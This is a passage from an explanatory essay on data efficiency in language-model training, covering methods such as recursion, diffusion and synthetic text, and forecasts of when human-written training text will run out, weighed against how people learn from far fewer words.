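| 100 million words | Recursive, 24 rounds | 404 million | 5.6 | 63.93 |

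Recursion added 0.73 points with the smaller corpus and 0.46 with the larger one. Ten times as much text raised the best standard score by 18.4 points, so if scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the text, a gain of 0.73 points is about what 10% more text would add. On BLiMP alone, the same calculation gives 23%.

The extra passes clearly did harm, but the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. Gülbahar and colleagues did not retune their settings for every run, and Kim and colleagues had found that heavy repetition needs far more weight decay than usual. The small recursive model scored best with 16 rounds of recursion and slightly worse with more. A shortage of computing power kept the larger recursive models well below the best size, which may have hurt their results. The largest still beat the 2025 GPT-BERT baseline at 100 million words, but the small one trailed AMLM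 at 10 million.

### New exercises from the same text

An ordinary language model predicts the same tokens from the same context on every pass through a text. A diffusion language model learns to restore tokens that the training program has hidden at random. The hidden tokens change from pass to pass, so a repeated page gives the model a partly new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula to compare the two types and finds that diffusion models do better when training data is limited. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, the diffusion entry beat GPT-2 on the language tasks. Changing the hidden tokens may also be why ELC-BERT could benefit from hundreds of passes.

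Another approach is to replace the fixed tokenizer. The two models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* consider the possible ways of splitting each word into pieces and learn during training which ones predict the text best. When trained on 100 million words, the better of the two averaged 53.7 on tests without fine-tuning, compared with 50.6 for GPT-2. When trained on 10 million words, that model did no better than GPT-2, and the other beat GPT-2 by less than a point.

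Researchers have also tried training a model first on patterns that a computer can generate without limit, such as the nested brackets that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues used, or grids whose cells change by a fixed rule. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary training, using equal amounts of computation. Repeating 100 million tokens of natural text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial patterns that they tried. They also reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4% from the grids, but it disappeared when they started both models from better-chosen random numbers. When training on the patterns was allowed extra computation, brackets and grids helped with 50 and 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion.

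### Text written by models

Developers also use language models to rewrite their training text, as the makers of Trinity Large did with trillions of tokens. A rewritten passage gives the same information in different words, so a model may learn more from it than from an exact repeat. As with Qwenfant, though, it is usually hard to estimate how much extra data the gain equals, because the model that wrote the text had its own training.

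Yang, Zhu and colleagues kept to the BabyLM limit of 10 million words but used part of it for compact restatements of passages, which left room for more text. Their first model scored 42.02 on the 2026 leaderboard, 0.22 points above the best model from any other team. That model also included several other changes, so the restatements may account for only part of the lead, or none of it.

Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating the extra text with a model that had trained only on the same 200 million tokens. They let it generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model predicted unseen text better than the first, which is surprising because the first had learned only from the original text. One explanation is that a model that learns from another combines what both would have learned separately,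 as an ensemble does. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, a single new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the computation to run.

### One order of magnitude out of five

The table collects the gains that can be expressed as extra text.

| Method | Text in the test | Data efficiency | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes, by the 2023 formula | 44 billion tokens | 3.7 | One pass |
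| Larger model with strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1 | A tuned recipe with repetition |
| Ensemble of five such models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | A tuned recipe with repetition |
| Eight separately trained models | 100 million tokens | 10 | The Slowrun's standard recipe |
| q0, 960 passes | 100 million tokens | 12.9 | The Slowrun's standard recipe |
| Recursive transformer | 10 million words | about 1.1 | Best standard model |

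Multiplying these figures would count the same gain several times, because the Slowrun ensembles already include repetition, large models and strong regularisation. Recursion and learned tokens might improve on the ensembles' gains, but Gülbahar and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

Two methods have therefore narrowed the gap by a factor of about ten, both with 100 million tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 100,000 times as many, so a data efficiency of 12.9 still leaves a factor of almost 8,000. At that efficiency, 100 million tokens are equivalent to 1.3 billion, or about a billion words, which is roughly the amount at which models began to show common sense in the experiments of Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues.

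There is less evidence for larger corpora. Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain is partly an extrapolation and stops at 1.6 billion tokens. Above that, the main evidence is Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison with four passes. Results from small experiments do sometimes hold for large models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that Muon, a training method from a similar public contest, is now part of large models such as Kimi K2. But developers can test a change like Muon at full size without a much longer run, whereas training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens for 960 passes would take 960 times as much computation as its original run. At the fourfold yearly increase that Kim and colleagues cite, the industry would need about five years to reach that amount.

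## Whether human learning shows that AI need not run out of data

AI developers run out of data when they can't get the additional human-written text they want for a larger model. The largest training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, while the text on the web probably grows by no more than 10% a year, so training sets will catch up with the supply if both trends continue. Some researchers think developers can avoid this limit because people learn to speak, read and do skilled work from a tiny fraction as much language. Human learning is good evidence that a way to learn from less language exists, but it doesn't show that engineers will find it before the text runs out.

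### How much text there is

The main estimate of the text available for training comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. They start from Google's index, which they estimate at about 250 billion web pages. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises their median to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that developers can train on 10% to 40% of this text without making their models worse, and that training on it repeatedly has the same effect as having two to five times as much. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, and probably between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The central figure equals the number of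 words that 330,000 ordinary people together hear and read by the age of 60.

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth a year, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as the most likely year for reaching that size, with an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the most likely year becomes 2027.

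Their forecast has changed before. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. They counted about 10 trillion tokens of it, half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

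Published token counts have since grown more slowly than forecast. The forecast trend would put the largest training sets at almost 60 trillion tokens in 2026. The largest count from an open model is 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 blog post. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have used more without publishing their figures. But even if 40 trillion were the true maximum, a return to 2.4-fold growth would use up the stock by about the start of 2029.

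Reaching the limit would slow progress but not stop it at once, because a developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still train larger models on them. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as another hundredfold increase in computation normally would, after which the gains level off. Developers could also look for more text, though it is expensive or legally risky. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using social media posts and private messages would delay the limit by about a year and a half, but training on them would be a grave violation of people's privacy.

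### The argument in four premises

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining will run out of data at some point, because data is "very clearly finite". Later in the interview he said there was probably a way to make machines learn as people do, and called people "a proof that it can be done". Written out in full, the argument would be:

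1. People become competent from fewer than a billion words.
2. Their competence is the kind that AI systems need.
3. Engineers can reproduce in a machine whatever lets people learn from so little.
4. They can do so before the text runs out.

If all four are true, a shortage of text need not limit AI progress.

The claim about a billion words is the safest. An ordinary 60-year-old has heard and read about 690 million words, and someone who reads for four hours a day will pass a billion but becomes competent long before that. Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people but are no less intelligent.

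### Counting the words of a thousand experts

The claim that people have the competence AI needs is harder to defend, because one person knows only a few subjects well, whereas a chatbot covers many. Sutskever told Patel that after 15 years a person knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply. A fair count would therefore add up the words read by all the people whose knowledge the model covers.

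Suppose a specialist reads about her subject for two hours a day over ten years. At 238 words a minute, she reads about 104 million words. A thousand specialists in different subjects would read about 104 billion. Adding the 185 million words that an ordinary 20-year-old has heard and read, once for each of 100 languages, brings the total to about 120 billion words, or 160 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has received about 60 times that total, compared with 42,000 times as much as a single 20-year-old. Accounting for the model's range of subjects and languages in this way shrinks the gap by a factor of about 700.

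The result depends on how many subjects the model is supposed to cover. With 100,000 subjects instead of 1,000, the specialists together would have read more than 10 trillion words, which is more than the model received. That total is probably too high, since a heart surgeon and a cardiologist read many of the same things. But specialists also learn a lot from patients, machines and colleagues, which a count of reading leaves out.

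Breadth therefore weakens the claim that people learn far better than models, but it has much less effect on the claim that text need not run out. The thousand specialists needed about 0.05% of the 300 trillion tokens available, and even 100,000 would have needed less than 5%. If a machine could learn from each text as well as they did, the existing text would be more than enough.

An AI system may not need to know every subject in advance. Sutskever described to Patel a system that, like a very able 15-year-old, knows little but is eager to learn, and that learns each job after being put to work. Such a system would need human-like learning even more than present models do. Patel writes in his essay that present models still learn slowly after pretraining. Each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write worked examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person can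 learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

Human learning shows only how much data it takes to reach a human level. A system meant to surpass the best scientists would have to learn things that nobody has written down. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to eventually require learning from real-world observations and experiments. More text, or better ways of learning from it, would not replace those observations and experiments.

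### Whether engineers could reproduce the advantage

Engineers can copy the human advantage only if they can build whatever causes it. In his essay, Patel suggests that evolution probably supplied good settings and goals for learning. If there are only a few of these, they would be easy to copy once somebody identified them. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is more cautious about copying the goals. Curiosity may be simple enough to rediscover, but selection shaped other human drives over hundreds of millions of years, and a machine would probably have to use additional computation to relearn them.

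Video games allow a small comparison between people and programs, because both can play the same game from the start. In an experiment the post describes, Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a wall or a key from a monster by looking. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 with the main visual cues hidden, and many resorted to memorising moves. Much of their speed had come from knowing what ladders and keys are for. A learning program without this knowledge mostly did no worse when the cues were hidden. If people's efficiency with language also depends on background knowledge, a machine would first have to acquire that knowledge, which at present it gets from text.

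Programs can also learn some games as fast as people do. EfficientZero V2 builds its own model of a game and plans moves inside it, so it can practise without playing the real game. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did far worse in others, scoring 100 points in *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. These games are small and have clear scores, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for anything as broad as language.

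Size is a third possibility. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger models need less text to reach the same loss. But the saving has a ceiling, which follows from the scaling law once it includes a term for N, the number of parameters:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The Chinchilla researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between parameters and text, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the text term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its text term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss, and it would need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The law may not hold for models far larger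 than the ones it was fitted to, but it gives no reason to expect that size alone would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Sight explains little of why people need less data than models, and active exploration may not explain much more. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on this question, points out that what children choose to explore doesn't look especially well chosen. This is mildly encouraging for developers, who can't give a model a child's experience of exploring the world, but it also leaves them with less idea of what to copy from human learning.

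### How long a tenfold gain would last

Even if engineers can reproduce whatever lets people learn from so little language, the human example doesn't show how long that will take. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how nuclear fusion powers the sun, but no fusion power station supplies electricity yet. By the Epoch forecast, developers have about two years before training sets reach the stock of text.

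Even part of this improvement would give developers more time before they run out of data. Suppose a new method let models learn as much from one token as they now learn from ten. Training sets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gain, which is one order of magnitude, would last 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6 years. That would move the date from 2028 to about the end of 2030. The growth rate is uncertain, and the range Villalobos and colleagues give for it implies a delay of 2.1 to 3.7 years.

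| Each token becomes worth | Delay at the current growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.8 years |
| 5 tokens | 1.8 years |
| 10 tokens | 2.6 years |
| 100 tokens | 5.3 years |
| 100,000 tokens | 13 years |

The roughly tenfold gains in data efficiency measured so far would delay running out of data by less than the table suggests. They come partly from training on the same text repeatedly, and the stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes a factor of two to five for that repetition. Counting the repetition only once reduces a tenfold gain to between twofold and fivefold, and the delay to between 0.8 and 1.8 years. The gains may also be smaller at the scale of a commercial model.

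A single gain in data efficiency would postpone the limit by a few years, because the demand for text grows exponentially. Gains that recurred every year could postpone it indefinitely if they kept up with the 2.4-fold annual growth in training sets. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. That would slightly outpace the growth if all of it came from getting more out of each token. But nobody knows what share does, and the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 orders of magnitude.

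The last row of the table gives the gap between a model and a 13-year-old. Thirteen years is a short time to gain from such a large improvement, but the calculation assumes that developers would keep wanting 2.4 times as much data every year. A model that learned as well as a person might not need nearly that much.

### Who expects text to run short

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a paper by Stanford researchers, states that developers have already exhausted the high-quality public text used for the largest models and now have to repeat it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a hard limit that is getting closer because computing power grows faster than the supply of text.

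These claims can be consistent with a stock of 300 trillion tokens. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of it is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion good tokens before any repetition. DeepSeek's V4 corpus of more than 32 trillion falls inside that range, so a developer who relies on Common Crawl may well have used most of its good text. The wider web holds about four times as much text as Common Crawl. Both papers are also about coping with scarce text, which is an incentive to stress the shortage. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* bases its warning on earlier forecasts, including Epoch's, rather than a new count.

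Others expect better algorithms to relieve the data shortage. Albert Gu, a machine learning researcher, writes in *More learning, less data* that developers are running out of new sources, and hopes that models will learn more from less data, as people do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn more like people. The company claims that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, which is about the ratio between a large model's training set and the words a child has heard. This ratio compares totals, so it is a poor guide to how much less data a new algorithm could need.

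The main alternative is text that models write themselves. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes training models to write new text that stays close to a human-written source, because models that learn repeatedly from unrestricted machine text lose the rarer kinds of human writing. The results are mixed:

- In a 2025 experiment described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a model learned to write one document from another on a related subject. Adding its output to the training text gave up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much distinct text would have given.
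- The experiments in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) favour paraphrased text over repetition for models with up to 600 million parameters and little data. Extrapolating from them, paraphrases stop helping models with 7 billion parameters or more once the data reaches four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is already past that point.
- Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as summarised in Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, concludes that mixing real and generated text can speed up training but doesn't beat high-quality real text.

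Generated data works better where a program can check it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a mathematical or programming task and trains on the ones a checker marks as correct. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation and considers it the main way models have improved recently. It turns computation into training data, so a shortage of web text matters less, but it needs expert-written examples and tasks with checkable answers.

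Fewer people argue that computation will run short before text does. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* comes closest. It argues that once developers have used up the easy improvements, each further reduction in data will require more computation. On this view the human example is misleading, because the brain is an enormous network that does a great deal of processing on very little data. Villalobos and colleagues also expect shortages of electricity and chips to slow the growth of training runs, and with it the demand for text, but only after about 2030. By contrast, *Generating Pretraining Tokens* treats computation as no longer the main bottleneck.

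People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same gap. The post contrasts Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks a better algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card, with Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks such an AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both believe current methods lack something fundamental, but they disagree about how hard it will be to find, and human learning provides no evidence about that.

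### What has happened in 2026

A shortage of text has not visibly slowed AI progress in 2026. The largest published token count for an open model has not grown since 2025. Yet Patel cites an Epoch estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so open models have kept improving at nearly the same pace.

Models have even improved at learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best model score of 0.5% when it released the games in March 2026, and a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI has not published how much text it trained Astra on, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed more text to improve.

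This progress is evidence against the idea that AI must stall as soon as pretraining text stops growing, but weaker evidence that models are becoming more like human learners. Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in the last few years. He attributes most of the improvement to more and better data, much of it written by paid experts or produced by reinforcement learning. He says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency.
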